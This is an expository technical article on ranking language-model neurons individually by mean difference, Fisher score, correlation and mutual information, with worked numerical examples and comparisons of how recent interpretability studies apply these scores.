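# Ranking neurons one at a time by mean difference, correlation and mutual information

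## What a neuron ranking takes in and what it returns

A neuron ranking lists a neural network's neurons in order of how closely each one's activity follows some property of the input. Researchers use such rankings to find the few neurons, among hundreds of thousands in a language model, that respond when a text is in French or when a name belongs to an athlete. The simplest ranking methods treat each neuron separately. They compare its activity on examples with and without the property, reduce the comparison to a single score, and keep the neurons with the highest scores.

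### Neurons, activations and concepts

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a long vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own output back. Within a layer, attention moves information between token positions, and then a feed-forward block, also called an MLP, works on each token by itself. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) writes the block as

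$$\text{FFN}(x) = g(x\,W_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}$$

where $x$ is the residual-stream vector at one token, the two $W$s are matrices of learned weights, and $g$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. The numbers $g(x\,W_{\text{in}})$ are the activations, one per neuron. Take a residual stream with only two coordinates, $x = (2, -1)$, and a neuron with input weights $(1, 0.5)$. Its weighted sum is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If $g$ is the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, the neuron's activation is 1.5. A second neuron with weights $(-1, 1)$ gets a sum of −3 and outputs 0.

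Many current models use a gated variant, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through the nonlinearity to get a gate value, and multiplies that value by the other sum. The product can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. For instance, a gate value of 1.76 and a second sum of −1.5 give an activation of −2.64. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore splits the activations of such neurons by sign before ranking them. The neuron in this example enters the ranking twice, with a value of 0 for its positive side and 2.64 for its negative side.

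The concept is the property that the labels record. The labels come from outside the model, for example from a linguist's annotations or the known source of a document. Most of the methods expect a yes-or-no label, so a property with several values must first be split into yes-or-no properties. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used parliamentary proceedings in nine languages to define nine concepts, each distinguishing one language from the other eight.

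### Recording the activations

A neuron ranking takes two inputs. The first is a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows, one per labelled example, and $d$ columns, one per neuron, where $X_{ij}$ is the activation of neuron $j$ on example $i$. The second is a vector $y$ of $n$ labels, +1 where the concept is present and −1 where it is absent. Scoring the neurons uses only $X$ and $y$, so the language model does not need to be run again.

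One decision in filling $X$ is where in the block to read the neurons' values. Gurnee and colleagues record them after the nonlinearity because the map from there into the residual stream is purely linear. A weighted sum of these values is therefore meaningful to the rest of the network in a way that a sum of values from before the nonlinearity is not.

It is harder to decide what counts as one example. If the concept belongs to single tokens, as verb tense does, each row can hold the activations at one token. But a French sentence of forty tokens has forty activations per neuron and only one label. Researchers usually reduce the forty numbers to one by averaging them, taking the largest, or keeping the value at the last token. This choice can change how texts compare. Suppose a neuron outputs 0, 0, 4, 0 on the four tokens of one text and 1, 1, 1, 1 on another. Both averages are 1, but the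 first text has the higher maximum (4 versus 1) and the second has the higher last value (1 versus 0).

The choice of tokens varies with the concept. For the language of a text, Gurnee and colleagues averaged over every token except padding. For compound words such as "social security" they used only the last token, and for facts about people only the tokens of the surname. In program files they skipped the first 50 tokens, which tend to hold licence text and other boilerplate. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) worked with whole words, averaging over the tokens of any word the tokeniser had split. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses either the mean over at most 64 tokens or only the final token.

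Averaging over each sequence greatly reduces storage. The parliamentary collection contains about 14.4 million tokens in 28,084 sequences. For a single layer of Pythia 6.9B, the largest model in that study, storing every token would take about 235 billion numbers, while storing one average per sequence takes 460 million. But averaging loses detail. After averaging, a neuron that fires only on French nouns looks much like one that fires only on French verbs, and both look like neurons for French. A single odd token can also distort an average. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) left the first token out of their averages because in most of their models its residual-stream vector was orders of magnitude larger than the others and inflated the results.

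### Scoring, sorting and refitting

With $X$ and $y$ in hand, the ranking itself is short work. Here is a complete case with four texts and three neurons.

| Text | Label | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, first | +1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| French, second | +1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Dutch | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| English | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The mean-difference score of a neuron is the absolute difference between its average on the French texts and its average on the others. Neuron 1 scores 4 − 1 = 3, neuron 2 scores 1 − 0 = 1, and neuron 3, with averages of 1 and 1.5, scores 0.5. Sorting from highest to lowest gives the order 1, 2, 3. Formally, a ranking is a permutation of the neuron numbers, and the top $k$ are its first $k$ entries, so for $k = 2$ the procedure returns neurons 1 and 2. A different score can give a different order. For example, a score that divides the difference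 by the scatter within the classes would put neuron 2 first, because its values don't vary within either class.

What comes out is an order and a set of scores. It contains no rule for deciding whether a new text is French, and so most studies add one more step and train a small classifier, a probe, on the $k$ selected columns only. The standard choice is logistic regression, which computes the probability of the concept as

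$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_k x_k)}}$$

from the $k$ activations $x$, with weights $w$ and an offset $b$ fitted to the labelled examples. With $k = 1$, a weight of 2 on neuron 1 and an offset of −4, an activation of 3 gives a probability of 0.88 and an activation of 1 gives 0.12. The name for such a classifier is a $k$-sparse probe.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* follows the full sequence on 113 concepts, with up to about 1,024 training examples for each. It ranks neurons by the absolute difference in mean activation, keeps the top $k$, and fits a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. It tests eleven penalty strengths on a held-out fifth of the training data, then refits on all the training data with the best one. Researchers usually judge the selection by the refitted probe's accuracy on new examples, although Antverg and Belinkov object that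 this mixes the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe.

### Why rank neurons at all

Ideally, we would find the set of $k$ neurons whose activations together predict the concept most accurately. A ranking does not search for this set directly because there are too many candidate sets.

Scoring every neuron in Pythia 6.9B one at a time takes 524,288 scores and a sort, since the model has 32 layers of 16,384 neurons. Testing every pair would take about 137 billion scores. Most studies search one layer at a time, which reduces the pairs to 134 million, but a layer still has 733 billion sets of three and roughly 4 × 10³⁵ sets of ten. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) and both of the neuron papers point out that choosing the best subset is NP-hard in general. No known algorithm solves every instance of such a problem in a time that grows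 only polynomially with its size. Particular instances can be much easier than the worst case, and exact methods exist for small $k$.

Searching over subsets of neurons also risks overfitting. With a few thousand examples and billions of subsets to try, some will fit the labels by luck. Guyon and Elisseeff note that ranking is fairly robust against this. Ignoring how variables combine introduces some bias but reduces variance.

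Methods for choosing neurons fall into three types, according to what they consult:

- A filter scores each neuron from its own activations and the labels, before anyone trains a classifier. All the scores at the centre of this subject (difference of means, correlation, Fisher score, mutual information) are univariate filters, meaning that the score of one neuron takes no account of any other.
- A classifier-based method first trains a probe on all the neurons and then reads importance off its weights. The common version, which *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) describes, adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. The penalty drives the less important weights to zero, and the size of each remaining weight gives the neuron's rank.
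- A search-based method tests sets of neurons. It may grow a set greedily, adding at each step the neuron that helps most given those already in it, or it may use an optimisation algorithm that can prove a set of $k$ to be the best.

Researchers combine these types in practice. Gurnee and colleagues used mean difference as a filter, keeping the 1,024 neurons with the largest values in each layer before running any of their more computationally intensive methods, including the searches.

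### Why feed-forward neurons

The same procedure applies to any list of numbers inside the model, including the coordinates of the residual stream. How much the result means depends on whether the individual coordinates are special in some way.

Little in the design of the residual stream makes concepts line up with individual coordinates. The layers read from the stream and write to it through weight matrices. If someone applied the same rotation to every residual-stream vector and built the opposite rotation into the matrices, the model would produce the same text from entirely different coordinates (leaving aside a few operations that act coordinate by coordinate). A concept that lay along coordinate 5 before the rotation might then be spread across all the coordinates.

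Rotating a layer's neurons before the nonlinearity and rotating back afterwards can change what the network computes, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. If two neurons have weighted sums of 1 and −1, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls axes that the architecture singles out like this a privileged basis, and argues that this encourages features to line up with them during training. They don't always line up, so a neuron can still respond to several unrelated things, and a concept can still be spread over many neurons, in which case a ranking finds pieces of it.

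The case against residual-stream coordinates has weakened a little. De Varda and colleagues took pairs of language models, matched each coordinate of one to the best-correlated coordinate of the other, and measured the correlation on held-out sentences. They then repeated the matching after random rotations. The original axes gave higher correlations in all 12 pairs, but the average difference was small (0.27 against 0.25). Rotations optimised for matching gave far higher correlations than either. De Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical" and suggest that the training algorithm may be one cause, since it scales the update of each weight separately. There is therefore some justification for ranking residual-stream coordinates, but much less than for ranking feed-forward neurons.

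In the older literature, "neuron" often means any coordinate of any vector. For example, Antverg and Belinkov ranked the 768 coordinates of word representations taken from three layers of multilingual BERT, an earlier kind of language model. Gurnee and colleagues use the word only for values straight after the elementwise nonlinearity, so these coordinates are not neurons by their definition.

### Where the method comes from

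Statisticians have long ranked variables one at a time, and the need became pressing as the number of variables grew sharply. According to Guyon and Elisseeff, few studies of variable selection before 1997 dealt with more than 40 variables. By 2003 tens of thousands were common, with gene expression measurements a typical source. A study might have fewer than 100 patients, some healthy and some with cancer, and between 6,000 and 60,000 genes for each. Ranking neurons is the same problem, with texts in place of patients, neurons in place of genes and the label in place of the diagnosis.

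Their survey also distinguishes between ranking genes to build an accurate diagnostic test and ranking them to learn which genes are involved in the disease, perhaps as leads for drugs. A good test can leave out a relevant gene if another carries the same information, and a list of all the relevant genes will usually contain more than the test needs. Interpretability researchers have mostly wanted to know which neurons are involved, but have mostly measured success by prediction accuracy.

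Antverg and Belinkov introduced the difference of means to language-model research as a standalone ranking method in 2021, under the name Probeless. The two methods they compared it with both depended on a trained classifier, and they wanted a ranking that the classifier's flaws could not affect. Probeless is also very fast, since it needs only averages and a sort. NeuroX, a software package for neuron analysis, includes the method. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) used that version to select neurons for a concept by comparing each neuron's average activation on that concept with its average on all other concepts.

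In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues compared the mean difference with mutual information and several other selection methods, and used $k$-sparse probes to look for more than 100 concepts in seven Pythia models. By then many researchers had begun to doubt that single neurons were the right thing to study. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, attribute the shift away from neurons partly to neurons that fire on many unrelated inputs and partly to facts that seem to be spread over many neurons. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, learned dictionaries that rewrite a vector of activations as a small number of active features, or latents. They kept the filters almost unchanged, but the columns of $X$ now held latents instead of neurons. For example, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) selects the latents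 with the largest absolute difference between the classes, and adds that a version normalised by each latent's mean activation would be more robust.

Some groups have since returned to neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* for studying them directly in a current gated model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

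## Mean difference, Fisher score and correlation

Mean difference, Fisher score and correlation all compare a neuron's average activation on the positive examples with its average on the negative ones. They differ mainly in what they divide the gap by, and that choice can reverse a ranking.

### The formulas

For a single neuron, let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be its average activations on the positive and negative examples, $s_1$ and $s_0$ its standard deviations within those two classes, and $p$ the share of the $n$ examples that are positive. The mean difference is

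$$\Delta = m_1 - m_0$$

The mean difference is in the same units as the activation. A neuron that averages 4.0 on French texts and 3.0 on other texts has a mean difference of 1.0, whether its activations usually vary by 0.5 or by 50.

The standardised difference measures the gap against the neuron's own scatter. Statisticians call it Cohen's $d$, and from here on $d$ stands for this score and no longer for the number of neurons:

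$$d = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{s_w}, \qquad s_w^2 = p\,s_1^2 + (1-p)\,s_0^2$$

The quantity $s_w$ is the pooled standard deviation within the classes. Textbooks often correct it slightly for sample size, but the correction multiplies every neuron's score by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking.

The Fisher score is $d^2$. Guyon and Elisseeff define the criterion as the variance between the classes divided by the variance within them, which equals $p(1-p)\,d^2$. The extra factor $p(1-p)$ is again the same for every neuron.

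The F-statistic comes from the analysis of variance, a standard test of whether several groups have the same average. It splits a neuron's total squared scatter into a part between the class averages and a part within the classes, divides each part by its degrees of freedom, and takes the ratio. For two classes this gives

$$F = (n-2)\,\frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta^2}{s_w^2}$$

The last score is the Pearson correlation $r$ between the activation and the label, which is 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations.

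### Why most of them give the same order

The correlation looks like a different kind of measure from the others, but with a 0/1 label it reduces to the mean difference over a standard deviation. Negative examples contribute nothing to the average of activation times label, so that average is $p\,m_1$. The average activation is $p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0$ and the average label is $p$. The covariance is therefore

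$$p\,m_1 - p\,\bigl(p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0\bigr) = p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)$$

The label's own variance is $p(1-p)$. Dividing by both standard deviations leaves

$$r = \frac{\Delta\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{s_t}$$

where $s_t$ is the neuron's total standard deviation, taken over all the examples together. The total variance is the sum of the within-class and between-class parts, $s_t^2 = s_w^2 + p(1-p)\Delta^2$. So $r^2$ is the between-class share of the total, $1 - r^2$ is the within-class share, and their ratio gives

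$$F = (n-2)\,\frac{r^2}{1-r^2}$$

Within one dataset, $n$ and $p$ are the same for every neuron, so $F$ and $d^2$ increase with $|r|$. Ranking by absolute correlation, the F-statistic or the pooled Fisher score therefore produces the same list. Ranking by the absolute two-sample t-statistic does too, because $t^2 = F$. However, the same $d$ corresponds to different correlations in datasets with different shares of positives. For example, a $d$ of 3 corresponds to a correlation of 0.83 when the classes are equal and 0.29 when 1% of the examples are positive.

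The raw mean difference can rank the neurons in a different order. In a sample of 500 French texts and 500 others, neuron A averages 4.0 on the French texts and 3.0 on the others, with a standard deviation of 4 in each class. Neuron B averages 0.3 on the French texts and 0.0 on the others, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each class.

| Score | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 1.0 | 0.3 |
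| Standardised difference $d$ | 0.25 | 3.0 |
| Fisher score $d^2$ | 0.06 | 9.0 |
| Correlation $r$ | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| F-statistic | 16 | 2,246 |

For neuron B, the total variance is 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.0325, the total standard deviation is 0.18, and the correlation is 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.18 = 0.83. The mean difference ranks A first, but every other score ranks B first by a wide margin. B is the far better detector of French. If the activations in each class follow a bell curve, a cut-off halfway between the two averages classifies 93% of texts correctly with B and 55% with A, compared with 50% for guessing.

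An F of 16 on a thousand examples is still strong evidence that A's two averages really differ. F grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples, while $r$ and $d$ approach fixed values, so a large F can come from a useful neuron or just from a large dataset.

It is harder to say how often real layers contain pairs like A and B. In the comparison by Gurnee and colleagues, rankings by mean difference and by F-statistic led to almost equally accurate probes, but both methods chose only from neurons that had already passed the mean-difference filter, which might have removed neurons like B.

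### A Fisher score that can disagree

Some versions of the Fisher score add the two class variances without weighting them by class size:

$$\frac{(m_1 - m_0)^2}{s_1^2 + s_0^2}$$

When the classes are of equal size, the denominator is exactly $2s_w^2$ and the order doesn't change, but with unequal classes it can. Suppose there are 100 positives and 900 negatives, and two neurons both have a mean difference of 1. Neuron C has a standard deviation of 2 on the positives and 0.5 on the negatives. Neuron D has 0.5 on the positives and 1 on the negatives. The pooled variances are 0.625 for C and 0.925 for D, so C ranks first by the pooled Fisher score (1.6 against 1.1). The unweighted sums of the variances are 4.25 for C and 1.25 for D, so D ranks first when the score uses those instead (0.8 against 0.24).

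We would expect C's pattern from a neuron that stays quiet without the concept and fires at varying strengths with it. When positives are scarce, the unweighted version gives such neurons lower scores than the weighted version does, because it counts the scatter of 100 positive examples as heavily as that of 900 negative ones. Anyone reporting "the Fisher score" on unbalanced data should therefore state which version they used.

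The pooled version has theoretical support. Guyon and Elisseeff point out that ranking by Fisher's criterion is optimal for Fisher's linear discriminant, a linear classifier, when the covariance matrix is diagonal, meaning that the variables don't vary together within the classes. The squared separation the classifier achieves is then the sum of the $d^2$ values of the neurons it uses, so the best $k$ neurons are the $k$ with the largest $d^2$. Neurons in a real layer do vary together, so the result describes an ideal case.

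### The first step of training a probe

The way a logistic probe learns gives a separate justification for the raw mean difference. Training lowers the logistic loss, which is the average negative log of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. The derivative of this loss with respect to the weight on neuron $j$ is the average, over the examples, of (predicted probability − label) × activation.

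Before training, every weight is zero. The best the probe can do with its offset alone is to give every example the same probability, $p$. The derivative at that point is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = p\,\bigl(p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0\bigr) - p\,m_1 = -\,p(1-p)\,\Delta_j$$

This derivative is the covariance from before with its sign reversed. For neurons A and B, it is −0.25 and −0.075. Gradient descent moves each weight against its derivative, so after one step the weight on each neuron is proportional to that neuron's mean difference. Ranking neurons by absolute mean difference therefore gives the same order as training a probe for one step and ranking by the size of the weights.

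The link also holds for probes with an L1 penalty ($\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute weights). A weight moves away from zero only if doing so lowers the loss faster than it raises the penalty. With A and B as the only neurons, both weights stay at zero when $\lambda$ is above 0.25, and the probe uses only A when $\lambda$ is just below 0.25. In general, as $\lambda$ decreases from a high value, the first neuron to get a nonzero weight is the one with the largest absolute mean difference.

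After the first step, the two methods differ because the predictions are no longer all equal to $p$ and each neuron's derivative depends on what the other neurons have already explained. The finished probe and the filter can still have much in common. Antverg and Belinkov compared the top 100 of 768 coordinates under three rankings and found that in most cases the largest overlap was between their mean-difference ranking and a ranking by the weights of a trained linear probe. They attributed this to both methods selecting neurons that separate the classes, but the derivative gives a more exact reason.

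A steep derivative does not guarantee a large improvement, though. Neuron A's derivative is steep because its activations are large, so even a tiny weight changes the predictions a lot, improving them on some texts and worsening them on others. If we approximate the loss by a parabola around the starting point, a single neuron can lower the loss by at most $r^2/2$, which is 0.008 for A and about 0.35 for B, from a starting loss of 0.69. The approximation is good for A but rough for B. So the mean difference measures how fast the loss falls at first, while the correlation measures roughly how far it can fall.

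If we standardise the activations before training, by subtracting each neuron's average and dividing by its total standard deviation, the derivative becomes $-\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;r_j$, which is proportional to the correlation. It is −0.06 for A and −0.42 for B, so B now enters the penalised probe first.

### Dividing by the scatter in recent work

Several 2026 studies use some form of standardisation. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) look for sparse-autoencoder latents that distinguish, for example, civil from uncivil statements at Californian council meetings. They filter out noisy latents, convert the remaining latents' activations to z-scores (subtract the average, divide by the standard deviation) and rank the latents by the absolute difference between the class means. They then keep between 16 and 256 latents and fit an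 L1-penalised logistic regression. A mean difference in z-scores is $\Delta/s_t$, which equals $r/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so their ranking is the same as one by absolute correlation.

The same is true, apart from the sign, of the score that *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues, 2026) uses to decide which neurons can be removed from a mathematics or coding model. The score is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation over all prompts, with target and other tasks pooled. With 800 prompts for the target task and 1,600 for the others, $p$ is one third and the score is 2.12 times the correlation, so it can never exceed 2.12, however well a neuron separates the tasks.

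Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, use two criteria to find neurons that respond to harmful requests. One is Cohen's $d$, with a threshold of 1.0. The other is a z-score, which selects neurons whose raw mean difference is more than two standard deviations above the average for their layer. Because this z-score standardises across neurons rather than within each one, it ranks the neurons in a layer in the same order as the raw difference. Suppose the mean differences in a layer average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Neuron A, with a mean difference of 1.0, has a z-score of 5 and a $d$ of 0.25, so it meets only the z-score criterion. Neuron B, with a mean difference of 0.3, has a z-score of 1.5 and a $d$ of 3, so it meets only the Cohen's $d$ criterion. The paper's main text describes neurons with both properties, but its appendix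 takes the union of the two sets, which would keep both A and B.

Liang and colleagues add Cohen's $d$ because one extreme activation can produce a large mean difference. If a neuron outputs 200 on one of 100 harmful requests and 0 on the other 99 and on 100 harmless requests, its mean difference is 2, but its $d$ is only 0.14. However, an outlier can also make $d$ understate how well a neuron separates two groups. If one of neuron B's 500 activations on French texts were 30 instead of about 0.3, its $d$ would drop from 3 to 0.38, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation much more than the mean.

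Thresholds on $d$ are also less selective than they seem. Psychologists conventionally call a $d$ of 0.8 a large effect. *DPN-LE* (2026), a method for locating and editing neurons tied to personality traits, reports that for openness, 40.5% of the 14,336 neurons in one layer of a LLaMA model exceed 0.8 in absolute value, and 30.4% exceed 1.0. In a Qwen model the shares are 50.1% and 38.5%. Under the bell-curve assumption, a neuron with a $d$ of 0.8 classifies only about 66% of examples correctly, so a layer can have thousands of neurons with "large" effects and no good detector. Taking the top $k$ avoids this problem, but it returns $k$ neurons even when none of them detects the trait well.

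### When raw scale is a nuisance and when it is informative

One reason to standardise is that a neuron's scale is partly arbitrary. If we double the weights of a gated neuron's second sum (the one that multiplies the gate value) and halve its output weights, the model computes the same function, but the neuron's activations and mean difference double. Its correlation, $d$ and F-statistic stay the same. A ranking by raw mean difference therefore depends partly on how training happened to divide the scale between input and output weights.

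Activation scale also differs between layers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measured how large an activation has to be to rank among the top 32, 64 or 128 in its layer. In the Qwen 3 models, this threshold grows tenfold from the early layers to the late ones. A single ranking by raw difference across all layers would tend to be dominated by neurons from late layers, which is one reason to rank each layer separately. Guyon and Elisseeff generally advise considering normalisation when variables are not on comparable scales. Gene researchers usually normalise because the quantities they measure vary by several orders of magnitude.

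*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) identifies language neurons by comparing the full distribution of a neuron's activations in one language with its distribution in another. Its main measure is the area the two distributions share, which doesn't change if all the activations double. As a check, the researchers replaced this measure with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance in activation units that one distribution must move to become the other. If the two distributions have the same shape, this distance equals the absolute mean difference. The researchers selected equal numbers of neurons with each measure in Llama-3.1-8B, replaced those neurons' activations with their average in other languages, and recorded how much worse the model predicted Wikipedia text.

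The neurons chosen by the scale-free measure raised the loss on the target language by 1.20, compared with 0.62 for those chosen by the Wasserstein ranking. The damage was also better targeted, at 198 times the effect on other languages for the scale-free measure and 117 times for the Wasserstein ranking. The researchers report that the Wasserstein ranking put the neurons with the largest variance first. Its weaker result is therefore evidence against using raw scale to judge a neuron's effect on the output. But the study measured only the gate value, and a neuron's contribution also depends on the second sum and on the output weights.

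Those output weights are the key to using scale properly. A neuron adds its activation times its output vector to the residual stream. Between positive and negative examples, its average contribution changes by an amount of size

$$|\Delta_j| \times \lVert w_j^{\text{out}} \rVert$$

where the second factor is the length of the output vector. Doubling the activations and halving the output weights leaves this product unchanged. If neuron A's output vector has length 0.2 and B's has length 1.5, the products are 0.2 and 0.45, and B comes first even though A has the larger mean difference.

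Standardising discards this information. A neuron that averages 0.003 on French texts and 0 on others, with a standard deviation of 0.001, has the same $d$ as neuron B. Unless its output vector is unusually long, it contributes almost nothing that later layers could respond to. So a standardised score is suited to finding the neurons that best reveal the concept to an observer, but scale is relevant when looking for neurons that might affect the model's behaviour. Even then, the size of a contribution doesn't show whether later layers respond to it.

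### Signed and absolute scores

In their main text, Gurnee and colleagues describe the score as the absolute difference between the class means. In their appendix, they give the formula without an absolute value and instruct the reader to keep the $k$ neurons with the highest scores. Taken literally, this ranking is signed and keeps only neurons that are more active on the positives. A neuron that averages 0.2 on French and 2.0 on the other languages would score −1.8 and rank near the bottom, although it may separate French from the rest well.

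Gurnee and colleagues have one label for female people and one for male people. Swapping the two reverses the sign of every mean difference, so ranking by absolute value returns the same neurons for both labels. A signed ranking returns a separate list for each label, one from each end of the ranking.

Sometimes it is better to rank by the signed score. Siam and colleagues want to delete the neurons that are most active on tasks other than the target. These neurons have the most negative scores, so ranking by absolute value would mix them with the neurons most needed for the target task. Guyon and Elisseeff note that signed correlations also let a researcher draw from both ends of the list and fix the proportion of positively and negatively correlated variables.

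In other cases the one-sidedness looks less deliberate. Liang and colleagues describe a large absolute gap but apply both thresholds to signed values, so a neuron whose activation drops when a request is harmful cannot qualify, however reliable it is.

The sign matters more in gated layers. The Pythia models that Gurnee and colleagues studied use GELU, whose output never falls below about −0.17, so a neuron with a low average is mostly off. In a gated layer, a large negative activation is as much a signal as a large positive one, because the neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream with the sign reversed. In the Llama and SmolLM3 models of the language-neuron study, gated activations were positive almost exactly half the time in every layer, while the gate values alone were positive only 25% to 29% of the time on average. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* also found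 that strong positive and strong negative activations are about equally common, and that the two signs respond to different directions in the input. A signed ranking can therefore leave out neurons that respond to the concept with strong negative activations.

Taking the absolute value of the final difference solves only part of the problem, because positive and negative activations can cancel when we average over tokens. Siam and colleagues avoid this by taking the absolute value of each activation before averaging. The other solution is to split each neuron into a positive and a negative side, as described earlier. The two treatments give different results, as two made-up neurons show:

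| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activations on two French tokens | 3, −3 | 3, 3 |
| Activations on two other tokens | 0, 0 | −3, −3 |
| Difference of plain averages | 0 | 6 |
| Difference of average absolute values | 3 | 0 |
| Difference on the positive side | 1.5 | 3 |
| Difference on the negative side | 1.5 | −3 |

Averaging the raw values fails to detect the first neuron, and averaging absolute values fails to detect the second. Using separate columns for positive and negative values detects both, but doubles the number of columns to rank.

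A neuron with a negative average can still have a positive mean difference. In the language-neuron study, between 63% and 72% of the English-specific neurons had a negative average gate value on English text. Methods that count how often a neuron is positive can overlook these neurons, but even a signed ranking by mean difference can keep them. For example, a neuron that averages −0.05 on English and −0.20 elsewhere has a difference of +0.15. Interventions to switch the model's output from English into another language produced the intended language 75% of the time with the negative-average English neurons, compared with 15% with the positive-average ones.

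### Several classes and continuous labels

Antverg and Belinkov designed their method, Probeless, for properties with any number of values, such as grammatical case. If $q_j(z)$ is neuron $j$'s average activation on examples with label $z$, its score is the sum of the absolute differences over all pairs of labels:

$$S_j = \sum_{z,\,z'} \bigl|\,q_j(z) - q_j(z')\,\bigr|$$

With two labels, this score is the absolute mean difference, or twice that if we count each pair in both orders. Suppose a neuron averages 4 on French, 1 on Dutch and 1 on English. Counting each pair once, its score is 3 + 3 + 0 = 6. A second neuron with averages of 4, 2.5 and 1 also scores 1.5 + 3 + 1.5 = 6. With three labels, the score is always twice the gap between the highest and lowest averages, regardless of the middle one. A neuron that responds strongly only to French can therefore score the same as one whose averages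 step down gradually across the three languages.

The F-statistic also extends to several classes. With $C$ classes, $n_c$ examples in class $c$, class averages $m_c$ and an overall average $m$, it is

$$F = \frac{\sum_c n_c\,(m_c - m)^2 \,/\, (C-1)}{\sum_c \sum_{i \in c} (x_i - m_c)^2 \,/\, (n-C)}$$

In the example with three equally common languages, the squared deviations of the class averages add up to 6 for the first neuron and 4.5 for the second. If the scatter within the classes is the same for both neurons, F ranks the French neuron first. F also weights each class by its size, whereas Probeless gives a label with five examples the same weight as one with five thousand.

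Neither the Probeless score nor the F-statistic is ideal for finding neurons that specialise in one language. With nine equally common languages, a neuron whose mean activation is higher by 1 on a single language has a Probeless score of 8, because eight pairs of languages differ. A neuron that is higher by 1 on four of the nine scores 4 × 5 = 20. If the scatter within classes is equal, the F-statistic is also 2.5 times as high for the second neuron. Both scores are higher for neurons that divide the labels into large groups. To find neurons for one particular language, it is better to rank the neurons once per language, comparing that language with the rest.

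A continuous label, such as a rating or a year, has no classes to average over. Gurnee and colleagues say that all their selection methods generalise easily to this case. For the scores in this family, the covariance replaces the raw mean difference, since it equals $p(1-p)\Delta$ when the label is 0/1, and the correlation replaces the standardised mean difference. The relation between $F$ and $r$ still holds, and so does the link to training, because the derivative of a linear probe's squared loss at zero weights is proportional to the covariance.

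Suppose four texts have ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a neuron outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 on them. The covariance is 0.75 and the correlation is 0.95. The square of the correlation, 0.9, is the share of the variation in the ratings that a straight line through the neuron's activations accounts for. A second neuron outputs 2, 0, 0 and 2 on the same texts. It responds clearly to extreme ratings, but its covariance and correlation are both zero because the rise at one end cancels the fall at the other. With a yes-or-no label, both measures are also zero for a neuron whose average activation is the same in each class, even if its distributions differ.

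## Mutual information and rank-based scores

Mutual information compares a neuron's whole distribution of activations in the two classes, so it can detect differences even when the class means are equal. AUROC and average precision ignore the size of the activations and use only how they rank the examples.

### What mutual information measures

Before anyone looks at a neuron, the uncertainty about the label is its entropy:

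$$H(Y) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

Mutual information is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2 and in nats when they are natural, and 1 bit is 0.693 nats. The label's entropy is 1 bit when half the examples are positive and 0.50 bits when one in nine is positive, as for one language among nine.

The mutual information between activation $X$ and label $Y$ is the average amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label, $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$. Suppose a neuron is either on or off, half the texts are French, and the neuron is on for 80% of the French texts and 20% of the others. Before we see the neuron's state, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Whichever state we see, one label then has a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits.

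For an activation that varies continuously, let $f_1$ and $f_0$ be its probability densities in the two classes and $f$ its density over all examples. Then

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{y} P(y)\int f_y(x)\,\log\frac{f_y(x)}{f(x)}\,dx$$

This is zero only if the two class densities are the same.

A probe with only an offset has a logistic loss of $H(Y)$ nats, and the lowest average loss that any classifier can reach from one neuron is $H(Y|X)$. The mutual information is the difference between the two, so it is the largest reduction in loss that any classifier, linear or not, can get from that neuron. Neurons A and B from the previous section, with $d$ of 0.25 and 3, have mutual information of 0.008 and 0.53 nats, out of a possible 0.69.

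A neuron's mutual information with the label can't exceed the label's entropy, because the remaining uncertainty about the label can't be negative. This maximum is the same for all neurons within one dataset, so it doesn't affect their order, but it matters when comparing concepts. A score of 0.4 bits is 40% of the maximum for a balanced binary label but 80% for a label that marks one language among nine.

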